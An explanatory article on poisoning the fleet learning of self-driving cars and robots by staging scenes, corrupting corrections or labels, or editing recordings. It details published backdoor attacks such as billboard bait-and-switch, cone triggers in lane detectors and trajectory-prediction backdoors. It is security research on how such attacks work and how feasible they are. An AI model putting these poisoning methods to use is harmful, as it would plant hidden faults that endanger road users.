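# Poisoning robot and vehicle fleet learning by manipulating real-world experience

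## How fleets learn from the machines in use

Fleet learning means retraining one shared model on data from many deployed machines and sending the new version back to all of them. Makers of self-driving cars rely on it, and developers of general-purpose robots have begun to, because test tracks and laboratories can't reproduce enough of the unusual situations that machines meet in ordinary use. The shared model is a policy, a trained network that turns a machine's sensor readings into actions. The recordings, actions, corrections and outcomes that the machines send back are called field data.

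Field data comes from streets, shops and workplaces that the developer mostly does not control. This makes data poisoning possible, that is, deliberately influencing training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker who can arrange what the machines encounter, what people teach them or how their results are scored may not need access to the developer's computers. How realistic such an attack is depends on the details of the learning loop.

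### One recording, from the street to the next update

In the talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, showed a clip of a car running self-driving software. The car passes a little too close to a man walking his dog at night, and the person behind the wheel takes over. An intervention is a human taking control from the policy like this, and the steering and braking that the car records during it are corrections.

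A fleet car's cameras run constantly and produce too much video to upload in full, so the car sends the developer only the recordings that match an upload rule, often called a "trigger" in the industry. A rule might be as simple as "the driver took over". People or software may then label the clip, for example by marking a pedestrian or the edge of the road. For a robot with a definite task, the most important label is the success label, which records whether a person or a detector judged that the attempt achieved the task. For driving, the label can simply be how the human used the wheel and pedals.

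The clip can then join a large training set, where it slightly changes the network's parameters. It can also serve as a test. Tesla replayed the night scene on newer software, and the simulated car gave the man and his dog more room. A new version that passes its tests goes out to the fleet, including cars that have never been near that street. The cars then record their driving under the new policy, so each version also shapes the data used to train the next.

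### Copying actions and rewarding success

Training can use a recording in two basic ways. Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a robotics paper whose experiment comes up below, give a compact formula for each. Imitation learning copies recorded actions. It adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make this number small:

L(θ) = − average of log π_θ(a | o, g)

Here o is what the machine sensed, g is its instruction, a is the recorded action, and π_θ(a | o, g) is the probability that the policy gives to that action. Lowering L makes the recorded actions more probable. The formula does not measure whether an action was wise, so training pushes the policy to imitate a careless swerve in the same way as a skilful one.

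Reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to success. It tries to make a different number large:

J(θ) = average of y over attempts made with policy θ, where y = 1 for success and 0 for failure

Failed attempts now carry information too. But y arrives only at the end of an attempt, perhaps after three minutes and thousands of small movements, so the software has to work out which movements contributed to the result. A common solution is a second network, the critic, which estimates how promising each action is in each situation. Training then shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. A single mark at the end of an attempt can therefore change the estimated value of every action before it.

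### Tesla's selected clips

Elluswamy said in June 2026 that Tesla ships its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles. A single network takes in raw camera video and other inputs and outputs driving actions. In an earlier talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), he spoke of 500 years of driving, more than the company could ever store, which it has to reduce to the part worth learning from. Some rules for choosing what to upload are conditions that engineers write, and others are small networks that look for a particular kind of scene. The software can also pick out cases where the model's prediction differed from what then happened. Such rules work during manual driving, which produced many of the rare scenes he showed.

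Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, an undated document for owners, describes fleet-learning clips as several megabytes each. Tesla says it collects them only in limited scenarios and only with the owner's consent. It uses the clips in training. In release notes reproduced in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026), Tesla credits reinforcement learning on hard examples from the fleet for better behaviour at complicated traffic lights, and infrequent fleet events for better handling of unusual objects that hang or lean into the road. In the notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7*, from later in 2026, Tesla asks drivers to help by selecting a reason for an intervention, so the driver now supplies both the correction and an explanation of it.

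Elluswamy also described a weakness of learning from so much raw video. He estimated that half a minute of driving amounts to about two billion input tokens, the small units into which a network divides its input. From these, the network must produce roughly two output tokens, for the next steering and acceleration. With so much input and so little output, many accidental patterns will fit the data. His example was a car that learns to brake when it sees tree branches shaking. He was describing an accident of training, but a poisoner would try to create the same kind of false connection with a cue they chose.

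All of this is Tesla's own account, and the company describes the kinds of upload rules but not their settings. In the 2026 talk, Elluswamy skipped the details of how Tesla mines the fleet for rare cases. An outsider trying to get a staged scene into the training set would have to guess these settings and details.

### Sixteen robots in a four-hour run

Robot developers have published far more about their learning loops. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a team from the robot maker AgiBot and partner institutions trained one policy for 16 two-armed robots. The policy was a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Four of its eight tasks were different kinds of grocery restocking. The other four were long tasks of three to five minutes: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing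 shoes into a box.

Before the fleet phase began, the team trained the policy on 652.5 hours of stored data. About half of it was human demonstrations, and the rest came from attempts by earlier policies and sessions in which an operator explored ways to fail. The robots then worked for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience. Operators took over when they judged that a robot needed help, and the system stored their movements in the same pool as the robot's own. Autonomous attempts and corrections both received a reward of 1 if the attempt ended in success and 0 otherwise.

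Two design choices affect how much influence a small amount of bad data could have. First, each training update drew about half its examples from the old store and half from the new pool, so 60 hours of fresh data carried as much weight as 652.5 hours of old data. If the draws within each half were even, an hour of fresh experience counted about eleven times as much as an hour of stored experience, and the ratio was higher earlier in the run, when the new pool was smaller. Second, the system moved data and policies quickly. In an eight-hour run of the same system, the median time from the end of an attempt to its availability for training was 41 seconds, and a new policy took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot.

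The average score rose from 0.76 for a policy that had only imitated demonstrations to 0.88 after reinforcement learning on the stored data, and then to 0.95 after the fleet phase. The paper presents this last figure as a 95% success rate, which is a little generous because it includes partial credit. The grocery tasks are scored as success or failure, but the score for each long task is an average over its steps, with half credit for a step with a minor flaw or a single retry. On the long tasks alone the score was 0.91. Wang and colleagues also note that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution. Because the reward depends only on the final result, it is the same however roughly the robot achieved that result.

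### Ninety-six robots and a yes-or-no label

Yu and colleagues designed Collective Experience Learning to avoid the most expensive requirement, people who stand ready to take the controls. Operators only mark each attempt as a success or a failure, reset the scene and monitor safety. The robots then learn from recordings of one another's successes. They don't copy actions from failed attempts, which the software uses only to choose which parts of the successful recordings to train on most (failure-guided retrieval). The method therefore aims at J through L, because the robots learn by imitation and the success labels determine which attempts they imitate.

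People still did much of the teaching before the label-only stage. Demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3% on five tasks, and training on operators' takeovers raised it to 81.0%. The label-only stage then raised it to 97.3%. On phone packaging, a ten-step job that takes two to three minutes, the rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots in training. The team measured this over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, so the learning carried over to new machines. This transfer is the main appeal of fleet learning, but it also means that a false lesson would spread beyond the robot that first learned it.

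The 96-robot run lasted one day, from 10:37 to 18:30 with an hour for lunch, and produced 9,834 attempts. Individual robots completed between 45 and 222 attempts, or roughly 0.5% to 2.3% of the total. Outside the lunch break, the fleet finished about 24 attempts a minute, and a person had to judge each one before it could be used for training.

Fleet size mattered a good deal. With only eight robots, the label-only stage made the policy worse than its starting point on phone packaging and on assembling a stool. In the earlier takeover stage, training with a single robot could lower success on the three harder tasks, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the policy was fitted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Narrow data did this harm without any attack, which makes it plausible that deliberately bad data could do more. Larger fleets seem to dilute such quirks.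 But each robot collected data for the same length of time whatever the fleet size, so larger fleets also had more data in total, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from variety.

### Retraining in hours and in releases

Both robot systems retrain within hours. Wang and colleagues' learner sends out a new policy every 50 training steps, and each robot loads it when its current attempt ends. Yu and colleagues' system also updates its policy on a fixed schedule of training steps while collection continues. Both teams formally evaluate the finished policy. A bad batch of data could therefore affect the robots' behaviour the same afternoon, and it could also affect the next batch, because the robots would collect it with the altered policy.

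Tesla delivers its driving software to customers in periodic releases. Version 14 came out in October 2025, and Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* (2025) described it as the first significant update since version 13 in late 2024. Version 14.3 followed in April 2026. Tesla may well retrain far more often internally, since release dates show only when customers receive the result. Tesla also tests the software before release, for example by replaying old interventions, and Elluswamy said that good evaluation has to catch faults before software goes into production. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also describes evaluating the company's driving system through simulation on a massive scale. In a loop of this kind, the effect of a poisoned clip has to persist through months of further training data and a round of testing before it reaches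 a customer's car.

### Where an outsider can affect the data

The faster learning loops have so far been less exposed to manipulation. Yu and colleagues ran all their robots at a single site with their own operators, so a stranger would have had little chance to rearrange a phone box or mislabel an attempt. Tesla's cars, by contrast, record public roads, and its customers take over from the software. Commercial robots in shops and homes would learn as fast as the experimental robots and be as exposed to the public as Tesla's cars, if developers deploy them as these papers propose.

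Four of the points of contact listed in the table lie along the path that a recording takes. The shared map, meaning road or traffic information that many machines read, is outside that path, but a false entry in it can still end up in a car's recordings as part of the policy's input. It can also mislead the car directly.

| Point of contact | What it contributes | Who could affect it | Example from a real loop |
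|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | Everything the sensors record | Anyone who can place objects or act in front of the machine | Tesla trains on rare objects that lean into the road, according to the release notes in Tesla North |
| The human correction | Actions for the policy to learn from | Drivers, remote operators, on-site staff | Wang and colleagues store takeovers together with the robots' own attempts |
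| The success label | The verdict on an attempt | The person who labels, or someone who can make a failure look like a success | In Yu and colleagues' method, the label decides which attempts the robots copy |
| The upload rule | The choice of recordings that leave the machine | Anyone who can cause the kind of event that the rule looks for | Elluswamy names disagreement between prediction and outcome as one way to select clips |
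| The shared map | Background information for many machines at once | Anyone whose reports the map accepts | Elluswamy lists maps among the inputs to Tesla's network |

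## Poisoning the training data versus deceiving a deployed machine

A sticker on the road can mislead a passing car. If the car uploads the recording, the sticker can also end up in the data that trains the next model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats these as separate attacks. Data poisoning corrupts the training data, whereas an evasion attack changes the input to an already trained model and leaves the model unchanged.

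NIST has separate taxonomies for predictive and generative AI. A robot policy doesn't fit neatly into either, but both include poisoning. The closest example to fleet learning in the NIST document is an attack on the detectors that protect industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant. An attacker can imitate a corrupted sensor's signals during the retraining period so that the retrained detector misses the real attack later.

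### Poisoning as a two-level problem

In a poisoning attack the attacker influences a limited part of the data, the developer trains as usual, and the attacker's success depends on the model that results. Written as an optimisation, this has one problem inside another:

Attacker: choose P from F, with |P| ≤ ε · |C ∪ P|, to make A(θ̂) as large as possible

Developer: θ̂ = the θ that makes L(θ; C ∪ P) as small as possible

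P is the set of poisoned examples and C is all the other training data. The bars denote the number of examples in a set, so ε is the highest poisoning rate the attacker can reach. With ε = 0.001 and a million clips in total, the attacker influences at most a thousand. F contains the examples the attacker could bring about. For an attacker on the pavement, these are the scenes they can stage, together with the driver's responses. L is the developer's training loss, such as the imitation loss given earlier, and θ̂ denotes the parameters that training produces. A is the attacker's score for the trained model. If the developer uses reinforcement learning, the second line maximises J instead.

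The nesting makes the problem hard because P affects A only through θ̂, so an attacker would have to train the whole model twice to compare two candidate poisons exactly. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that solve such problems for simple models like linear regression, where the attacker picks the examples that most increase the mean squared error. These attacks may require full access to the model and its training data. An attacker with less knowledge can design the poison against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one.

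An outsider to a fleet cannot hand P to the developer. They stage events, and upload rules, labellers and filters determine which events reach the training set. If s(P) is the part of P that gets through, the developer minimises L(θ; C ∪ s(P)), and the outsider knows neither s nor C.

Evasion has only one level:

Attacker: choose a scene o′ to make π_θ(a′ | o′, g) as large as possible, with θ fixed

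Here a′ is the action the attacker wants from the machine, and o′ is any scene the attacker can arrange. The attack involves no retraining, so the attacker can try a scene and see how the machine responds.

### The attacker's aim and the poison's label

Different poisoning attacks correspond to different choices of A. For general degradation, A is the average error over ordinary situations. NIST calls this availability poisoning, because it can make the system unusable. This kind of attack is the easiest to notice, since standard performance measures drop. For a targeted error, A is the probability of a wrong action in a few chosen situations, such as at one junction.

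A backdoor needs a score with two parts:

A(θ) = rate of the chosen action when the trigger is present − λ · loss of ordinary performance when it is absent

The weight λ represents how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. A model with a good backdoor would pass any ordinary test that doesn't include the trigger. NIST classifies targeted errors and backdoors, like evasion, as integrity violations.

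Whether a poison is clean-label or wrong-label depends on the examples in P, not on the attacker's aim. A worker who marks a spilled drink as a successful pour creates a wrong-label poison. A clean-label poison could consist of clips in which drivers brake sensibly for a ball that rolls into the road, always near the same unusual sign. Braking is correct in every clip, so a reviewer has nothing to fix. The network may still learn to brake for the sign, much as Elluswamy's car learned to brake for shaking branches. Vassilev and colleagues note that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but they regard the assumption behind them as more realistic, since many attackers have no control over labels.

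Most of this research concerns classifiers, which name what is in a picture. Vassilev and colleagues say that data poisoning applies to every kind of learning, but nearly all the clean-label targeted attacks they list had been tested only on image datasets. A policy that produces a long sequence of movements may be easier or harder to poison, and only experiments on robots and driving models can show which.

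### From stickers on the road to edited files

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S with software from 2018. The researchers first tried to hide a real lane line from the car, but succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines, and reasoned that a network that handles poor markings so well might also accept a false one. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The car, which was steering itself, mistook them for a continuation of its lane and drove into the lane for oncoming traffic. The team had broken into the car's computer to study its vision software, but the sticker attack did not require that access.

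This was evasion, because the stickers didn't change the model's parameters and removing them would have ended the error. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published, Tesla said the demonstration was not a real-world concern, because a driver can easily override Autopilot and should always be ready to. Tesla's software has changed a great deal since, so the result is weak evidence about its current cars, but researchers have kept finding new physical attacks on vision systems. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes reflective patches on traffic signs that only a car's headlights activate, and posters that blend into the road surface and make detectors register objects that aren't there.

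Suppose a recording of the stickers then enters a training set. This is plausible even for the 2018 car, whose software saved copies of camera images so that another program could send them off for diagnostics and product improvement. If the driver grabbed the wheel and steered back, which is the override Tesla pointed to, the recorded action is correct, and training on the clip teaches the next model to ignore such stickers. This resembles adversarial training, in which a developer deliberately trains a model on deceptive examples with correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues consider adversarial training one of the most promising defences against evasion, although it usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs.

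The same images do harm if their labels are wrong, perhaps because the driver fails to react or because automatic labelling software also mistakes the stickers for a lane line. The next model then learns the false line as a real one. Whether this counts as poisoning depends on what the person who placed the stickers intended. Someone who only wanted to misdirect a passing car carried out an evasion attack that damaged the training data as a side effect. Trying to change the next model is attempted data poisoning, even if an alert driver's correction defeats the attempt.

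A prankster who stands a cardboard pedestrian in the road as a joke, with no thought of training, is not a poisoner either. NIST defines both availability and integrity attacks as "deliberate interference", and the prankster means to interfere only with the car, not with its training. But the prankster's clip has the same effect on the parameters as an identical clip with the same label from a poisoner, so the developer has just as much reason to find and remove it.

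Intent is thus part of the definition, and it should also affect how defenders respond. A poisoner whose scene doesn't make it into the training data may change it and try again, whereas a prankster has no reason to care whether a scene is used for training. A poisoner also picks scenes for their effect on the model, so each clip is likely to do more damage. But a prank that became popular could produce far more clips than a careful attacker would risk staging.

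The clearest case of data poisoning is an employee who edits stored recordings or labels to change the model, without staging anything in the physical world. If the employee alters the model's parameters directly, NIST calls it model poisoning. Corrupting a label by mistake is an error, though it may have the same consequences.

### Attackers by access

NIST sorts attackers by capability, such as control over training data, a finished model's inputs, or source code. For a fleet, starting from the attacker's position is more practical. The table gives the usual case for each position.

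| Attacker | What they can change | What they must know to poison the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | The scene around the machine, but rarely the label | Which scenes the machine uploads, and how a driver or labeller will probably respond |
| Passenger or owner | The scene and, for a person at the wheel, the correction and the stated reason for it | Which takeovers the developer keeps, and how much weight one car's data carries |
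| Paid operator | Corrections, success labels and the way the scene is set up between attempts | How the developer checks labels and compares operators |
| Data supplier | Whole batches of recordings or labels before delivery | The customer's acceptance checks, and what other data will dilute the batch |
| Insider | Stored files, labels and upload rules, and perhaps training code and tests | Which reviews and access logs would reveal the change |

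A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot take control of the car and so has little advantage over a bystander. An owner can drive the same car past the same spot after every update and see whether anything has changed, which is a slow version of what NIST calls query access.

A bystander knows very little about the model but may still know enough for evasion. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that people who jam or spoof a vehicle's sensors need some knowledge of the hardware but none of the neural networks behind it. A poisoner is mostly uncertain about what happens after the sensor records the scene. The paper also describes driving models that developers trained in the cloud in simulation, verified and then sent out to cars. A staged street scene would have no direct route into a model trained on simulated data, but fleet learning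 provides one.

Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later input. A bystander could in principle manage both by showing a machine the same object while it is collecting training data and again after it has been trained. A data supplier can plant the association between a trigger and a behavior from an office, but somebody then has to put the trigger in front of a machine, unless it turns up on its own.

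### Slower and less certain, but longer-lasting

An evasion attacker can learn from each attempt. In another part of the 2019 work, Tencent Keen Security Lab showed pictures on a screen to a Tesla's camera and used the car's response to improve them, until the wipers started on a dry windscreen. A poisoner who targets a fleet with periodic releases might wait months for one result. If nothing changed, they could not tell whether the car had failed to upload the scene, a filter had removed it or other data had outweighed it. The poisoner would also have to stage more scenes, because not all would be selected for training. If one staged scene in 200 reached the training set (an invented figure), a thousand stagings would yield five clips on average.

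Vassilev and colleagues likewise consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training. The real incidents they list, which include a chatbot and a spam filter, all involved systems that updated continually. The experimental robot fleets, which turn new experience into new policies within hours, resemble those systems more than Tesla's cars do.

A successful poison may also wear off. Vassilev and colleagues report that most backdoors in federated learning disappear if the compromised machines stop taking part regularly, although attackers can make them more durable. Fresh field data could plausibly weaken a poison in a similar way, but this is only an analogy, because machines in federated learning send in changes to the model instead of recordings.

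An evasion attack ends when somebody peels off the stickers. A fault learned from poisoned data remains after the scene that caused it is gone, and to remove it the developer has to notice it, find its cause among a huge number of clips and usually retrain the model. The fault also spreads to every machine that receives the update. A sticker that fools one car will probably fool others with the same network, but a person has to place stickers wherever the attack is to work. After poisoning, general degradation and many targeted errors occur without anyone at the scene to trigger them.

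Some more invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a set of stickers before someone removes them, and all 1,000 make an error. Suppose also that a poisoned fault would cause an error in a situation that each of Tesla's 1.3 million cars meets once during the life of a software version. If the poison had a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving selection, training and testing, the expected number of errors would be 1,300, which is 300 more than the stickers cause. But on average, 999 of every 1,000 poisoning attempts would cause no errors, and the other would cause 1.3 million.

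## Staged scenes and altered roads as training data

A bystander who stages a scene rarely controls its label, so the scene usually has to do harm while correctly labeled. This is possible because training strengthens a network's reliance on anything in a recording that helps predict the label. If a picture of a dog appears beside every green traffic light in the training data, the network may learn to rely on both the dog and the lamp, since they predict green equally well. The fault stays hidden until someone shows the picture beside a red light, which the network may then read as green.

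### How a correct label teaches a false cue

Consider a toy classifier that tells green lights from red ones by adding up two pieces of evidence:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A positive score means green. The lamp gives x₁ = +1 when it is green and −1 when it is red. On a billboard beside the lamp, the attacker pairs a picture of a dog with green and a picture of a cat with red. The dog gives x₂ = +s and the cat gives x₂ = −s, where s is how prominent the billboard is compared with the lamp. Lights without a billboard have x₂ = 0.

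Both weights start at zero. If a share f of the images includes a billboard, the first training step raises w₁ by some small amount k and w₂ by k·f·s. Now the attacker swaps the pictures, so that a green lamp has a cat next to it:

score = k − k·f·s² = k(1 − f·s²)

The classifier gets this light wrong when f·s² is greater than 1. With billboards at 3 of 37 lights, f is about 0.08, so the billboard must be about 3.5 times as prominent as the lamp. A billboard can easily be that prominent, since a lamp looks tiny from 30 metres away. Real networks have millions of weights and take many training steps, so this calculation only illustrates why a large, conspicuous cue can matter even when it is rare.

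Robot policies learn such cues without any attacker. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0, a VLA, on two batches of real demonstrations. In one batch, the camera was always at position A and the robot always followed instruction C. In the other, the camera was at B and the robot followed instruction D. When the team gave instruction D with the camera at A, the robot carried out C, because it relied on the camera position and ignored the instruction.

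Xing and colleagues also measure how much an irrelevant feature, such as the background, gives away about a relevant one, such as the position of an object. On their scale 1 means that it gives away everything and 0 means nothing. For two batches of equal weight that have no backgrounds and no positions in common, the value is

Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety, in bits, of the backgrounds and positions within each batch. With one background and one position per batch, C is 0 and Ī is 1. With four equally common backgrounds and four equally common positions per batch, C is 8 and Ī falls to a third. Overlap between the batches lowers its upper limit further. A large, mixed fleet dataset should therefore weaken accidental cues. It offers less protection against a cue that appears only in the attacker's scenes, because no other recording contradicts it.

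### Bait and Switch

In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) carried out the billboard attack in CARLA, a driving simulator. This appears to be the only published experiment in which an attacker poisoned a driving system's model purely by changing the vehicle's surroundings, though those surroundings were simulated.

The target was a network that recognises the colour of traffic lights. The team first trained it in a town with 24 lights, where it reached 99.57% accuracy. In a second town, with 37 lights, its accuracy was only 65.51%, so a developer would have good reason to retrain it there. The scenario assumes an honest human who labels every light correctly.

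In the bait stage, during retraining, the attacker runs electronic billboards beside some of the traffic lights. The billboards show a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. In the switch stage, when the retrained cars are in use, the attacker changes the pairings to show a cat with green, a fish with red and a dog with yellow. The traffic lights work normally throughout.

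A network that the team retrained on clean data scored 98.25% in the second town on test images that included billboards, so the billboards alone did not confuse it. The poisoned networks did much worse on the swapped pictures:

| Lights with billboards during retraining | Accuracy at those lights | Accuracy across the town | Estimate for the other lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 37 | 77% | 85% | 86% |
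| 5 of 37 | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| 9 of 37 | 64% | 73% | 76% |
| 18 of 37 | 62% | 63% | 64% |
| 37 of 37 | 33.89% | 33.89% | none left |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the false cue carried over to junctions the attacker had not tampered with during retraining. Their town-wide figures seem to include the poisoned lights. The last column gives estimates without those lights, assuming each light supplied the same number of test images. These estimates still support the conclusion, since with only three lights poisoned, the network misread about one image in seven at the other 34.

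With all 37 lights poisoned, accuracy was close to chance (one in three), though the network may not have been guessing. Every swapped picture pointed to a wrong colour, so a network that relied only on the billboards would have scored zero. The lamps must still have had some influence.

Developers often retrain only the last layers of a network, which takes less computation. The team tested this with 18 poisoned lights and found that it reduced the damage but didn't prevent it. When they retrained about 21% of the parameters, accuracy was 73.66% at the poisoned lights and 77.64% across the town. Retraining 42% gave 65.66% and 69.90%, and retraining all of them gave about 62% on both measures. The attack also worked about as well when the team moved the billboards by a few metres between training and testing, or used different pictures.

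These results came from conditions that suited the attacker. The tests did not include real roads, with their weather, dirt and half-hidden signals. The network was a small image classifier with about 11 million parameters, and the team scored it on single images without testing whether a car would have run a red light. A modern driving policy works from video and can also take account of crossing traffic or the car in front. The retraining data came from one town, where the attacker had reached at least 8% of the lights. In a fleet dataset, the same three lights would be mixed with lights from thousands of towns.

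The paper also does not report how the poisoned networks scored with the original pairing of pictures and colours. They probably did well, since both cues agreed, but a developer's ordinary tests would mostly show lights without billboards.

### Real cones and edited photographs

Experiments with traffic cones look more realistic because real vehicles took part. In *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2022) used a pair of unusually arranged cones as the backdoor trigger. They digitally inserted the cones into between 20 and 100 of 3,626 training photographs and redrew the annotated lane lines to lead the wrong way. With 20 edited photographs (0.6%), four kinds of lane detector were off by an average of 16 to 25 degrees from the true direction when the cones were present, compared with 1 to 3 degrees for clean detectors on the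 same images. On photographs without cones, the poisoned detectors did as well as clean ones.

The team then put real cones on real roads. In one test, a small unmanned vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees beside the road. This is good evidence that a physical object can trigger a backdoor. But the backdoor came from edited files, and the experiment did not test whether real cones could plant one.

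Han and colleagues also made a version with correct annotations, but it depends on control over an image's pixels, which someone arranging objects on a road does not have. They altered a photograph so that it looked normal at full size but turned into a different scene, with cones and a different bend, when the training software shrank it.

If an outsider placed real cones on the road, the images would normally still get correct annotations, which would teach the detector to ignore the cones. To repeat the billboard trick, the outsider would have to place the cones where they predict the correct annotation during training, for example only at left-hand bends, and then put them at a right-hand bend once the detector is trained. Nobody seems to have tried this with a lane detector.

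Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, made the edited images look more natural. They used an image generator to add a patch of mud or a cone to 10% of the training photographs, about 8,800 in the larger of their two datasets, and changed the lane annotations to match the attack. They assume the attacker has the original training data and knows which lane detector the developer will use.

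For the physical test, Liao and colleagues took 100 photographs of real cones on closed roads, by day and by night, and reported a success rate of 57%. The paper calculates this rate from points along the predicted lane lines, not from the number of failed drives, and no car steered by the predictions. The test covered one detector and one type of attack, which shifts the lane lines sideways. The same attack had reached 74% on edited images, and the team attributed the drop to differences between the training images and the real scenes. As in the earlier cone study, the attacker altered the physical scene only after training.

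### Staging the past and the future

Trajectory prediction looks like a better target for an outsider. It forecasts where other road users will go, and its training label is what they did next. Someone who performs a manoeuvre in front of a recording car therefore supplies both the cue and a correct label. Two drivers could stage a cue from one car and a response from the other.

The published attacks have not used this opportunity. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) edited the recorded paths in a public dataset of 32,186 training examples, including the future paths that serve as labels. They mention that an attacker could record their own driving to supply the cue and the response, but did not test this. In their attack, the attacker drives only after training, to perform the cue near the victim.

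Messaoud and colleagues' results help show which cues a staged attack could use. One cue was a car about 25 metres ahead of or behind the vehicle whose path the model predicts. The model learned this cue badly when they edited 10% of the data. At 30% it learned the cue, but its error on ordinary traffic rose from 3.5 to 3.9 metres. They think the reason is that the dataset already contained many ordinary cars in the same place that were not followed by the planted response.

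A cue that combined position with braking worked much better. Editing 5% of the data, about 1,600 examples, raised the average prediction error when the cue was present from 3.5 metres to 6.7 metres for one response and 4.6 metres for another. The cue worked even when the braking car was behind the vehicle in question, where it should hardly affect that vehicle's behaviour. Rare patterns generally worked best. This fits the billboard experiment, in which most lights had no billboard but none had a billboard that contradicted the attacker's pairing. A poisoner would therefore want a cue that seldom occurs naturally, though an odd object also makes it easier for an investigator to connect the clips once a fault has appeared.

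Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, report higher success rates, between 74% and 93% depending on the model and the measure. An attack succeeded if it worsened a prediction by more than a metre. In 5% of the examples, they altered a nearby car's past path and gave it a harmful future one. They then bent the lanes on the map, which nobody can do to a real road, until the harmful path looked like normal driving.

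Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also selected the examples they expected to influence the model most. Without this selection, the attack's success rate against one model fell from 89% to 71%. A bystander can't select examples from the developer's dataset, so these figures are probably an upper limit for attacks that use staged scenes.

### Everyday objects as backdoor triggers

A cue can be an everyday object. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven common objects as triggers, and items such as sunglasses and bandanas were effective against facial recognition. The scenes were physically staged, with people photographed wearing the objects. But according to *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), such studies of physical triggers had relied on wrong labels, so the attacker still needed access to the dataset.

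An attacker may not even need to take photographs. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, looked for objects that already appear together in large public image collections. Jeans, for example, often appear with skateboards, guitars and motorcycles. If an attacker relabels the pictures in which jeans appear with these things, jeans become a trigger. The attacker has to change the labels, but doesn't need to stage scenes or edit pictures. The worry for a fleet developer is that a careless or dishonest labeller could turn objects already present in the data into backdoor triggers without altering any recordings.

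Attacks from 2025 and 2026 use more lifelike triggers but still rely on tampering with data files. *BadDreamer* (2026) adds doctored samples to the fine-tuning data of a driving world model, which predicts how a street scene will develop. The trigger is a delivery rider in a yellow helmet. The attack succeeded in 86.2% of end-to-end tests with this rider, 24.6% with a similar rider in blue, and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle.

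*Mirage* (2026) comes closer to a staged attack. It keeps every label correct, and its trigger is a patch that someone can mount on a real object in front of a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. But the attacker still has to insert the poisoned samples into the dataset, for instance by compromising data collection. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the attacker changes only labels. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra et al., 2025), the attacker edits robot demonstrations, which is also how backdoor attacks on vision-language-action models (VLAs) usually start.

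No published experiment from these two years seems to have poisoned a driving or robot policy through physical access alone. This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because editing files is much easier than staging scenes, and a researcher who wants to know whether a model can learn a backdoor has little reason to stage them. Wenger and colleagues cite the labour of taking thousands of photographs as an obstacle to research on physical triggers.

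### The argument for a staged attack on a real fleet

A staged attack on a real fleet needs four things to be true:

1. Fleet machines record the staged scene.
2. Enough of the recordings enter the training set.
3. The model learns the false cue from them.
4. The attacker can use the cue later.

There is strong evidence that machines record staged scenes. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector cast false lane lines onto a test track, and the car's camera captured them as part of the scene. This was an evasion attack, but a recording made for training would contain the same lines.

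There is almost no public evidence on whether developers would select staged scenes for training. Patel and colleagues left this step out. Their simulated car saved images whenever it was within 35 metres of a light, and the poisoned images went straight into retraining. Real fleets discard most of what they record. A good bait scene is also uneventful, with a green light, a dog on a billboard, and a car that drives on without the driver intervening. Upload rules based on takeovers or failed predictions would give no reason to keep it. A more eventful scene is more likely to be uploaded, but a reviewer would also have more to notice.

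The evidence that a model **learns** the cue is fair for small models and narrow data but poor for a fleet. The billboard experiment supports this step directly. The π0 result suggests that large modern policies have the same weakness, at least when the data is narrow. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, prove that, under mild conditions, an attacker who changes a learner's environment during reinforcement learning can teach it any chosen policy. But this attacker controls the rewards and how the environment responds to actions, which is far more than someone with a few props controls on a public road.

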